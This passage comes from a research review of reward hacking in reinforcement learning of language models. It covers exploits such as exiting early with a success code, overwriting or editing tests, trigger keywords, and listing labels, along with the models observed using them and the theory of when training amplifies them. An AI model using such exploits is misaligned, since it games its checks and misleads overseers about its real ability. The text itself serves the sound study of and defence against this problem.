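In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the method with open-weight models at the UK AI Security Institute. They generated about 70,000 documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described three ways to cheat on programming tests. One was to end the program with a success code before the tests run. After training on these documents, the models named these hacks in 25–30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%.

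Without hints in the prompt, the models that knew about the hacks used them extremely rarely, and the original models never did. This difference matters for reinforcement learning because a model has to sample an exploit before training can reinforce it. Both Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, then learned to hack in both of their runs, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B did not in either of theirs. When the prompt instead described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned them at most settings of the drift penalty.

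Golechha and colleagues also had to increase the group size and raise the clipping limit to get hacking from planted documents alone. A higher clipping limit lets the probability of a rewarded token grow more in one step. Both changes should help training reinforce a rare exploit. They also switched to harder programming problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, and report that this made hacking more consistent. That fits the incentive argument, but they changed several things during development and don't report testing difficulty separately.

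GPT-OSS-120B learned no hacks from planted documents, yet it found many unaided in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. One likely reason is that those environments could be exploited in more ways. Models could overwrite tests, read the expected answers, replace Python modules or end the program early. If twenty different exploits work on a task and the model tries each of them once in 100,000 attempts, it will try one of them about once in 5,000 attempts. Golechha and colleagues' environments had only three intended hacks. They had also trained the model on documents and instructions before reinforcement learning, so the two runs started from different versions of the model.

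### An exploit that paid well and still disappeared

In the Wordle study, all seven attempts to produce a hacking model with GRPO failed. Wordle turns a guessed letter green if it is in the right place and yellow if it is elsewhere in the word. The flawed rewards gave credit for coloured letters, so a model could score higher by collecting more of them instead of finding the word quickly. In the first attempts, doing this brought only about 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than playing well, and some of the models became better players instead.

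The sixth attempt gave extra reward for yellow letters and summed the reward over all turns, which favoured long games. A player who collected letters could now receive an estimated reward of about 3.2 to 3.4 per game, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver. This advantage of about 1.2 should have been large enough to drive learning. The games got longer and the reward rose around groups 60 to 80, but both had fallen again by group 100. The model's play had hardly changed in the final test. A seventh attempt without the drift penalty also failed.

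The figure of 1.2 is what a skilled exploiter could earn, and the model wasn't one. In 200 games before the sixth attempt, its six-turn games earned about 2.0 on average, no more than the estimate for a fast solver. Its two-turn games earned about 1.1, so the rewards somewhat favoured longer play. But training could reward the profitable version of the strategy only after the model had sampled it. The relevant e in the incentive argument is therefore the success rate of the exploits that the model actually tries.

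The temporary rise in average game length is weaker evidence of hacking than it looks, because each average may well come from a single group of eight games with the same secret word. The reported averages of 5.38, 6.00 and 3.75 turns are all rounded multiples of one eighth, and a difficult word could have produced the same rise. Training was also very short, at 100 groups or 800 games, whereas Qwen3-4B made more than 20,000 attempts before it regularly overwrote the LeetCode tests. With only one random seed, the study shows that a model can fail to learn an exploit that would increase its reward in a short run, but not that it would also have failed with longer training.

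The same small model could learn the exploit from examples. After fine-tuning on 16,000 moves by a scripted player that collected letters, it earned much more of the flawed reward and won only 12.5% of its games.

### Willingness to try the exploit

Models that are equally able to exploit a checker can differ greatly in how often they try. EleutherAI's fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of new exploits when prompted to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS succeeded on about 25% and Qwen on less than 5%. If the request brings w close to 1 and leaves e unchanged, w without it was about 0.7 for GPT-OSS and below 0.15 for Qwen. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's lower tendency to exploit without being asked also explains why its Qwen models learned to hack so slowly during reinforcement learning.

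In the two-strategy model, this willingness is the same on every task, but difficulty can change it. In Thaman's benchmark, even models that almost never hacked the standard tasks hacked the hard variants more often. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses hacking only while an honest solution is manageable. Yudelson and Ivanov saw a possible mechanism in the reasoning of their trained GPT-OSS model. The model usually considered how to solve the problem first and then turned to cheating, sometimes after an honest attempt had failed.

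Hard tasks therefore affect how soon a model finds an exploit, as well as whether training selects for it. Suppose a model passes the checker through an exploit once in a million attempts on easy tasks and once in 10,000 on hard ones. With 2,048 attempts per step, the first exploit pass would take about 490 steps on average on easy tasks and about five on hard ones.

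## Random checker errors, weak tests and repeatable exploits

The incentive argument requires a repeatable exploit, so e must be the success rate of a method, not of a single program that passed by luck. The method doesn't have to work every time; if it works on half of the tries, e is 0.5.

The cause of a checker's mistakes determines whether they give the model such a method. When errors are random, the checker passes a fixed proportion of wrong answers, or rejects a fixed proportion of correct ones, whatever the answers contain. Other errors are persistent but specific, as when a weak test suite accepts one buggy program every time because none of its tests reaches the bug. A triggered error depends on a feature that the model can learn to produce on many tasks, such as a keyword that makes the checker pass any answer.

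In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the type of error affects training more than its frequency. Random errors usually just delay learning, while false passes that the model can learn to trigger can stop progress or destroy its ability at the task, sometimes even when they are rare at first.

### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. Let TPR (true positive rate) be the probability that a correct answer passes, and FPR (false positive rate) the probability that a wrong one does. Their difference,

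$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

is known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that does no better than a coin toss, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than correct ones. (This J is unrelated to the average reward J in earlier sections.)

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability u, and a single logit controls u. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers have an average advantage of (FPR − μ)/σ and correct answers have (TPR − μ)/σ, which is higher by J/σ. Leaving out the learning rate, the law of motion is

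$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u^2(1-u)^2.$$

This is the earlier equation for the exploit attempt rate, with wrong answers in place of exploits, correct answers in place of honest attempts, and GRPO's division by σ added. The share of wrong answers falls toward zero if J is positive and rises toward one if J is negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J stays above zero, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the final outcome.

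To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. They used groups of eight attempts and no drift penalty. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try.

| Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
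| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The experiment doesn't show whether noisy training eventually catches up, because the noisy runs were still behind the clean ones when training ended.

In the two runs with J = 0.3, false passes did more damage than false rejections. The early part of Rad and colleagues' law explains this better than the late-training formulas they link it to. At an accuracy of 12.8%, rewards vary less when the errors are false rejections, so GRPO divides by a smaller σ, and learning is about 2.3 times as fast as with false passes in very large groups and about 1.25 times as fast in groups of eight. The late-training formulas imply the opposite, because the error rate eventually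 falls as 1/t² if every correct answer passes but only as 1/t if some don't.

Other experiments match the theory less closely. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when the checker gave the wrong verdict on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a 30% error rate, where J is still 0.4. Completely random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21 points, although J is zero for such rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and the gains mostly didn't carry over to other model families.

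Random errors also give the model nothing to exploit. Let c be the probability that an honest attempt is actually correct. Its chance of passing is

$$h = c\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-c)\cdot\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + J\,c.$$

A deliberately wrong answer passes with probability e = FPR, so h − e = Jc. If J is positive, the advantage of trying honestly over submitting a deliberately wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the task gets harder and c falls, but it never reverses. The incentive argument therefore depends on a different kind of checker error.

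### One exploit among many wrong answers

J compares correct answers with the average wrong answer. If most wrong answers fail and one kind nearly always passes, that average is a poor guide to which way training will go.

In the running example, honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, and the model tries an exploit with e = 0.9 in 1% of attempts. About 95% of all attempts are wrong. If the checker makes no other mistakes, fewer than 1% of those wrong attempts pass, so J is about 0.99, which is nearly perfect. But if the update can change only the choice of strategy, training still replaces honest solving with the exploit, because the exploit's expected reward is 0.9 and honest solving's is 0.05.

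J is never negative for a checker that accepts every correct answer, no matter how easy it is to cheat. Suppose 10% of attempts are correct, 60% are exploits that pass and 30% fail. Two-thirds of the wrong answers pass, so J is one-third and the law of motion predicts that correct answers will become more common. In the three-logit model from Moya and colleagues, where each outcome has its own logit, correct answers become rarer. The exploit's logit rises six times as fast as the logit for correct answers, and probability shifts to the exploit from correct answers as well as from failures.

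Rad and colleagues extend their model to many kinds of wrong answer but give them all the same FPR. No kind is then favoured over another, and when J is positive, the remaining wrong answers spread evenly across the kinds. An exploit breaks this assumption because its FPR is higher than that of other wrong answers. The exploit should then be compared with whatever honest behaviour the update can reinforce, without averaging in the many wrong answers that always fail.

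### Planted triggers in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by adding them to an otherwise exact checker. The models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. Because they still had the exact checker, they could track the true success rate alongside the training reward.

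The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 fresh problems.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
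| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three outcomes. In a delay, the true success rate rises more slowly than in clean training but ends up close to the same level. This happened with random errors and with systematic false rejections, which the model can learn to avoid. In a plateau, the success rate improves but then stops at a lower level. With the 10% tolerance, almost every answer passed by about step 50, which left little difference in reward for the model to learn from. In a collapse, the model loses the ability it had.

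Even extreme false rejections caused only a delay. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead evaded the language detector by filling its answers with repeated English words.

The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues made the checker's tolerance one-sided, so that it accepted near misses only above the true value, or only below it. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes than the two-sided one, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because it pushed them towards consistently over- or underestimating. How easily the model can control what triggers a false pass also matters. When the checker passed wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, false passes usually stayed below 30%, and they mostly just delayed training.

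The outcomes for the main errors were stable across three random seeds, and OLMo3-32B showed the same pattern in shorter runs. But the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it.

Some checkers have accidental flaws that resemble planted keywords. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the checker, a language model, tended to accept answers that opened like a chain of reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of the ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judging model accepted.

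### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

Both keywords guarantee a pass, so e is 1 for both, and expected reward under the flawed checker favours using either. After training on "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then usually worked through the sum correctly, but after training on "python" it wrote Python-like code that was never run and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, let S_t be the set of outputs that contain it, and let A*(y) be the advantage that output y would get from the exact checker. Then

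$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t} A^*(y).$$

This is itself a comparison of expected rewards, but of true rewards. For one problem and a large group, let f be the trigger's frequency, c_t the share of correct answers among outputs with the trigger, c_o the share among the others, and σ* the standard deviation of the true rewards. The formula becomes

$$C(t) = \frac{(1-f)(c_t-c_o)}{\sigma^*}.$$

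The conditional advantage C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger are correct more often than outputs without it. Under the flawed checker, the corresponding gap is 1 − c_o, which is never negative. This gap measures the incentive to use the trigger, while C(t) measures how the behaviour that comes with the trigger affects correctness.

To test the measure, they trained OLMo once for each of 51 three-word phrases, and each time the checker passed any output containing the phrase. All of the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the model's outputs before training. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

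| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | True success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause plateaus. Even the rarer ones spread, because correct solutions often contain them and training reinforces both together. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common at the start. For example, "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Rarer phrases of this kind, such as "let me verify", usually faded, and the model learned to do the arithmetic.

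Success rates per attempt don't explain that last result. They favor "let me verify", which always passed, over honest solving, which initially succeeded on about 16% of problems. The race between skill and the exploit may explain it. In that model, honest ability wins if the initial honest success rate is well above the exploit's pass frequency. The honest rate was roughly 16% in both cases, while the pass frequency was about 6% for "let me verify" and 13% for "reason step by". The second gap is small enough for the exploit to win if skill grows a little more slowly. This is only a rough check, since there was one run per phrase and the phrases differ in more than frequency.

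### A trigger that works only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues came closest to varying e directly by making the "python" trigger unreliable. When the trigger always worked, both models collapsed. When it passed wrong answers 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen started to collapse, then began to recover around step 100 and ended below the level of clean training. When the trigger worked half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was close to normal.

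If success rates had stayed fixed, even the weakest version, with an e of 0.5, should have beaten honest solving, because the models solved only 16% to 21% of problems at first. But the honest success rate could rise to about 86% for Qwen and 94% for OLMo, so it could overtake an e of 0.5 early in training and an e of 0.8 only towards the end. Qwen's recovery resembles the runs by Bottman and Oblomkov in which honest answers declined and then came back as the model got better at them.

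Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. That can't be right, because conditional advantage is defined using the exact checker, so it stays the same when a change in how often the trigger works changes e.

The experiment also shows that an exploit can still matter when its success is partly random. The verdict on each "python" output was partly random, but the model could always write another one. The trigger therefore had a definite success rate, which purely random errors don't give to any particular kind of wrong answer.

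### Reward errors that speed up honest learning

Some reward errors do no harm, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies these errors by how they affect the speed at which the true reward rises. Its theory covers a simplified model with one prompt, a fixed list of outputs and exact gradients.

An error is usually benign if the mistaken reward is still below the model's average, since training makes such outputs less likely anyway. Errors on very improbable outputs are benign too. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on outputs that are rare enough at first, training on either gives almost the same model for a given length of time. This holds even with exact gradients, so the reason isn't just that the model fails to sample those outputs. But the initial probability required for this guarantee falls exponentially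 with the length of training, so the result doesn't rule out a rare exploit that is harmless for a while and becomes common later.

Beneficial checker errors involve mediocre outputs. If every output has its own logit, each logit grows in proportion to the output's probability times its advantage. Suppose the best output earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and everything else earns −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so the best and mediocre outputs have similar advantages, 1.82 and 1.62. But the mediocre output is a hundred times as common, so its logit initially grows about 89 times as fast. The model then concentrates on the mediocre output, and learning almost stops.

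Giving the mediocre output a reward of −1 is an error, but it removes the trap. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start. An error can also create the trap. A bad output that wrongly earns a middling reward can delay honest learning for a long time, even though the correct answer earns more. An exploit that earns only partial credit could cause the same delay. Comparing expected rewards would correctly predict that honest solving eventually wins, but a real run might stop long before that.

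They tested the practical version of this on Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts that each set two rules for the reply. One reward gave half a point for each rule the model followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one rule was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that rule, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the rules were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. Exceptions included cases where the model learned both rules quickly with partial credit but failed to learn them with the all-or-nothing reward.

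### Weak tests that accept particular wrong programs

A typical coding checker's tests miss some bugs, though it has no magic keyword that makes it accept wrong code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how these missed bugs affect training, using problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred automatically generated tests per exercise.

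Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of these exercises, using the original tests as the checker in one set of runs and only the extra tests in the other. Everything else was the same, with five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO in each set. Zhang fixed the main comparison and the criterion for judging it before running the experiment. The criterion was whether training on the weak original tests lowered accuracy on 292 other problems by less than 1.5 percentage points, as measured by the extra tests.

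The model trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The runs with weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training, but almost none of that extra reward corresponded to a measurable difference in ability.

False passes didn't become more common either. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. Some of the extra tests were faulty, so not all of these programs were wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases and classed about 48% as genuinely wrong.

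No exploit developed from the weak tests, although they seemed likely to encourage wrong code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so the whole update favoured programs that fail the extra tests. A wrong program that gets past weak tests will also do so every time the model writes it. Several findings help to explain why no exploit developed.

The wrong programs had no obvious trick in common. In the largest persistent cluster, all 55 genuinely wrong records were different programs, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. Zhang also sampled from the untrained models, kept only the false passes, and looked for 11 recurring wrong outputs. Nine were at least as common in this sample as among the trained models' false passes (seven under a different way of averaging). Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models already made,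 and that the models didn't learn to exploit the tests.

When a group contained both false and genuine passes, they earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favour the wrong programs. Those programs could still have spread, because plain gradient training can amplify the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes. The more important reason they didn't is probably that a bug that slips past the tests for one exercise is useless on the next. Rewarding such a bug doesn't teach the model a general method, whereas rewarding the empty test function does.

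These programs are also honest attempts, so their false passes count towards h, not e. Weak tests make honest attempts more likely to pass, which slightly reduces the advantage of any real exploit in the same checker, but they also make the training reward a worse measure of ability. This would change if the model learned a general habit that helps it pass weak tests, such as ignoring unusual inputs, because it could use that habit on many problems.

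Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The share of false passes fell slightly in the first and stayed flat in the second. Further runs of 800 steps showed no growth in either, though a rise of about four points could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs. The experiments covered only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and fairly short training. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks, where a model might find more general ways to pass weak tests.

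A quick test before training can at least show where false passes will occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The results predicted false passes during training with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A checker can also omit the same part of the task on every problem, which lets a model exploit it without a bug or a keyword. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of several trains, some going east and some west, and has to find a rule that separates the two groups. A good rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tests only whether the proposed rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

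A model can therefore pass by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on. GPT-5-mini did this openly on one puzzle. On another, GPT-5 disguised the list as a rule by writing, in effect, that a train goes east if it has any of several individually named cars.

To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues applied the same rule to a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A rule about red cars still works there, but a list of names doesn't. Renaming therefore cuts e to zero and leaves h unchanged for genuine rules.

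The shortcut became more common as the puzzles got harder. Across all models, the ten easier levels produced 40 shortcuts and the ten harder levels produced 458. GPT-5-mini also used more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, with 0 at low, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The researchers found shortcuts in GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, but none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which they class as models without RLVR.

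We would expect this from the incentive argument, because finding a rule gets much harder with complexity while copying out the labels stays easy. But the counts come from tests of finished models, so they show how the models behave on hard puzzles but not how training rewarded that behavior. The models with and without RLVR also differ in many other ways, and outsiders don't know which checkers OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

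A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence about training. They trained two copies of the same base model with the Olmo 3 method, changing only the checker. With the original checker, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles opened partway through training and kept growing. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero. This shows that the flaw in the checker caused the shortcut, though the experiment didn't vary difficulty separately. Unlike the buggy MBPP programs, listing the labels works on every puzzle in the training set.

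## Exploits that work on only some tasks

The empty test function works on every problem in its environment, but many exploits work on only some tasks. A training set often mixes tasks with different checkers, and an exploit that passes one checker may fail another. Whether training favours such an exploit depends on which tasks it works on and how well the model can tell those tasks from the others.

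Suppose 70% of the training tasks are easy for the model, with an honest success rate of 0.8, and 30% are hard, with a rate of 0.02. An exploit works on 5% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. It always passes on those tasks (e = 1) and always fails on the rest.

| Strategy | Pass rate on easy tasks | Pass rate on hard tasks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve honestly everywhere | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.566 |
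| Exploit everywhere | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.185 |
| Exploit only on hard tasks | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| Exploit exactly where it works | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.720 |

If the model attempts the exploit at the same rate w on every task, the direction of training depends only on the average rewards of exploiting and of honest solving across tasks, as in the selection result for mixtures of policies. The gradient of average reward with respect to the logit of w is w(1 − w)(0.185 − 0.566). This is negative, so training removes the exploit even though it passes 25 times as often as honest solving on the hard tasks.

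If the model can tell easy tasks from hard ones and can attempt the exploit at a different rate on each, it learns to solve the easy tasks and exploit the hard ones. This is because the exploit's expected reward is 0.75 lower than that of honest solving on easy tasks and 0.48 higher on hard ones. The model can learn this without identifying which hard tasks have the flaw, and identifying them exactly would add only 0.01 to the average reward.

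### Partly shared tendencies

Real models lie between these two cases, because an update on one task also changes behaviour on others. Let κ be the fraction of each push on the exploit's logit that carries over from one kind of task to the other. (This is an illustration, not a published model.) With attempt rates w_E on easy tasks and w_H on hard ones, the logit for hard tasks moves at the rate

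$$\frac{dz_H}{dt} = 0.144\,w_H(1-w_H) - 0.525\,\kappa\,w_E(1-w_E).$$

The two constants are the gaps of 0.48 and 0.75 multiplied by the shares of hard and easy tasks.

If both attempt rates start at 1%, the attempt rate on hard tasks rises from the beginning when κ is below about 0.27. With more sharing, it falls at first and then rises, because the attempt rate on easy tasks falls faster, which weakens the push against the exploit. At κ = 0.5, the attempt rate on hard tasks drops by about a tenth before it starts to climb. At κ = 0.9, it drops from 1% to less than 0.05%, and reaching that low point takes more than forty times as long as the exploit would need to reach 50% with no sharing. A real run would probably end before the rate started to climb.

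The mixture of tasks matters as much as whether they share an attempt rate. With a shared rate, the exploit would earn more expected reward than honest solving once hard tasks made up more than 61% of the training set. Developers increase the share of hard tasks when they filter out tasks that the model already solves.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also favours the exploit, because rewards vary little on tasks that almost every attempt fails. At w = 0.01 and in very large groups, the division raises the hard tasks' push towards the exploit from 27% to about 65% of the easy tasks' push against it. Training still favours honest solving, but it would favour the exploit if more than about 40% of the tasks were hard.

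### How many tasks must share the flaw

*Wrong the Same Way* reports an experiment that varies availability directly. A tiny neural network with about 100,000 parameters learned to answer 64 multiplication problems, such as 7 × 8. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong one. The number of checker errors therefore stayed the same, while the number of problems for which the checker accepted the same wrong answer varied from one to all 64.

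Before reinforcement learning, an average of 12.8% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% and accuracy at 84%. The share in individual runs of this second kind ended between 2% and 56%, so the average rise isn't reliable. Training with sampled GRPO gave a clearer result. The share of wrong answers fell when few problems accepted the same one and rose when more than about a quarter did.

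When the experimenters then gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that an update on one problem couldn't affect another, the dependence on availability disappeared. This is good evidence that influence between problems caused the dependence.

The paper derives a threshold for this influence. Under simplifying assumptions, the push from other problems favours a wrong answer over the right one when

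$$u_{\text{eff}} > \bar V,$$

where V̄ is the model's pass rate. The quantity u_eff is the fraction of problems that accept the wrong answer, with more weight on problems where the model is likely to give it and where an update transfers strongly. The shared-tendency rule has almost the same form, since it compares the exploit's average availability with the average honest success rate. And because V̄ rises as the model learns, an exploit can gain early in training and lose later.

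Because of this weighting, fixing an error shared across problems can improve accuracy more than fixing the same number of scattered errors. In another experiment, the checker accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one that was the same on every problem and one that varied. Final accuracy was 98.7% with the shared error removed and 90.9% with all the scattered ones removed. With a larger learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

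At the largest learning rates, even wrong answers that only one problem accepted became more common, so the direction of the effect can change with the learning rate. Each wrong answer was also a single two-digit string that the network learned from planted examples, whereas an exploit in a coding task is a method that can take many forms.

### SimHack: how hacking spreads between problems

The most detailed data for language models come from Deng and colleagues, who recorded more than 19 million attempts at LeetCode problems across 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the model could overwrite the test function, and in the other 20 it could hard-code the worked examples. In each run, the loophole was available on every problem, so the runs are evidence about how tasks influence each other, not about what happens when only some tasks can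 be exploited.

The onset of hacking is the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks. A run that never reaches this point counts as reaching it at its last step. In the overwriting runs, hacks include failed attempts at the exploit and working programs that come with harmful replacement tests. Onset therefore depends on how often the model tries the exploit, not on how much of its reward comes from it.

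Hacking must have spread from problem to problem in these runs. The overwriting environment has 992 problems, and a step normally uses 16 of them, so each problem comes up only three or four times in a run of average length (about 220 steps). That is too few for the model to learn the exploit separately on each one.

Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem shifted the onset even when the starting model stayed the same, so the initial hacking rate did not determine it.

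To predict the onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator, also called SimHack. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack, and anything else. At every step, it samples attempts from these probabilities, computes their advantages roughly as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the current batch. Each problem has a small set of fitted numbers for how strongly its outcomes affect other problems and another for how strongly other problems affect it.

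They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight training set-ups for the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by an average of 11.3%. Using five real runs of a set-up to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5%, partly because a median of five noisy runs is still noisy, while the simulator can repeat a set-up a hundred times. For the lowest learning rate, both errors were zero, probably because no run reached the onset before it ended. Without that set-up, the averages are about 13% and 27%. A simulator without influence between problems might also predict well, so this accuracy is only indirect evidence for the influences the fitted simulator estimates.

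By those estimates, some problems are likely to spread hacking. In the hard-coding environment, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. This fits the distinction between lucky bugs and repeatable exploits.

### Why order and group size changed the onset

Runs with 32 or 64 attempts per problem tended to reach the onset of hacking in fewer steps than runs with 16. Deng and colleagues suggest that with more attempts, the model is more likely to discover a rare hack, which training then reinforces. That is plausible, but they measure onset in steps, and a step with 64 attempts per problem contains four times as many attempts as one with 16. The model may therefore have started hacking after fewer steps but not after fewer attempts.

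They attribute the early onset of hacking with easy problems first to honest passes becoming too rare late in training to compete with hacks. This is harder to accept, because with fixed success rates the two-strategy model predicts that an easy-first order should delay hacking. An exploit that always works has an advantage of only 1 − h, which is small on easy problems. The attempt rate reaches one half once the sum of the advantages over all steps so far reaches a certain threshold, and starting with easy problems makes that sum grow more slowly than under a random order.

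The finding and the model may not conflict. Deng and colleagues report that the easy-first order led to hacking earlier than many of the alternatives, but four of the seven alternatives were chosen to delay hacking. If the easy-first order also leads to hacking earlier than a random order, something outside the fixed-rate model must be responsible, such as how skill and hacking each transfer between problems.

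Those four orders were the most promising in the simulator out of a larger collection designed by hand. In real training, the average onset under them was 96.6% later than under the four ordinary orders (random, easy problems first, hack-prone problems first and hack-prone problems last). The models also wrote slightly more correct programs before the onset, a relative increase of 4.7%. Across all eight orders, the predicted and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

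The delay occurred in real runs, so order alone can roughly double the time before hacking dominates. It is less clear how much of the delay is due to the simulator, because the researchers had designed the candidate orders to delay hacking. Even a random choice among them might have done better than the ordinary orders.

### Countdown-Code: a few examples of cheating

Seeing someone else use an exploit can also make a model use it often enough at the start for it to spread. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can pass by finding a correct expression. It can also pass any puzzle by changing the target to something easier or by making the test always return "True".

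They first trained eight models on the puzzles with reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to prepare examples for fine-tuning. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and about 1.2% of the solutions they kept (fewer than 200) were exploits. The filter couldn't remove them because it relied on the flawed test they exploited.

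After fine-tuning on these examples, the models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning then made several of them cheat more often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles when it gave its most likely answer and on 85% with random sampling. When Khalifa and colleagues repeated the training without the cheating examples, the same model stayed honest and solved about 78% of the puzzles. This is strong evidence that the examples introduced the exploit and that reinforcement learning amplified it.

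The examples also determined which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always edited the test, as in the examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating without examples, always changed the target.

Some models were less susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B stayed honest, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time. But when the researchers raised the share of exploits to 5–20% of a smaller set of 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B cheated in about 80% of attempts. Two other small models also started cheating earlier when the share was higher.

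Three models were tested on HumanEval to see how far the tendency extended. Up to three tests per problem were visible and the rest were hidden, and another language model judged which programs cheated. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning.

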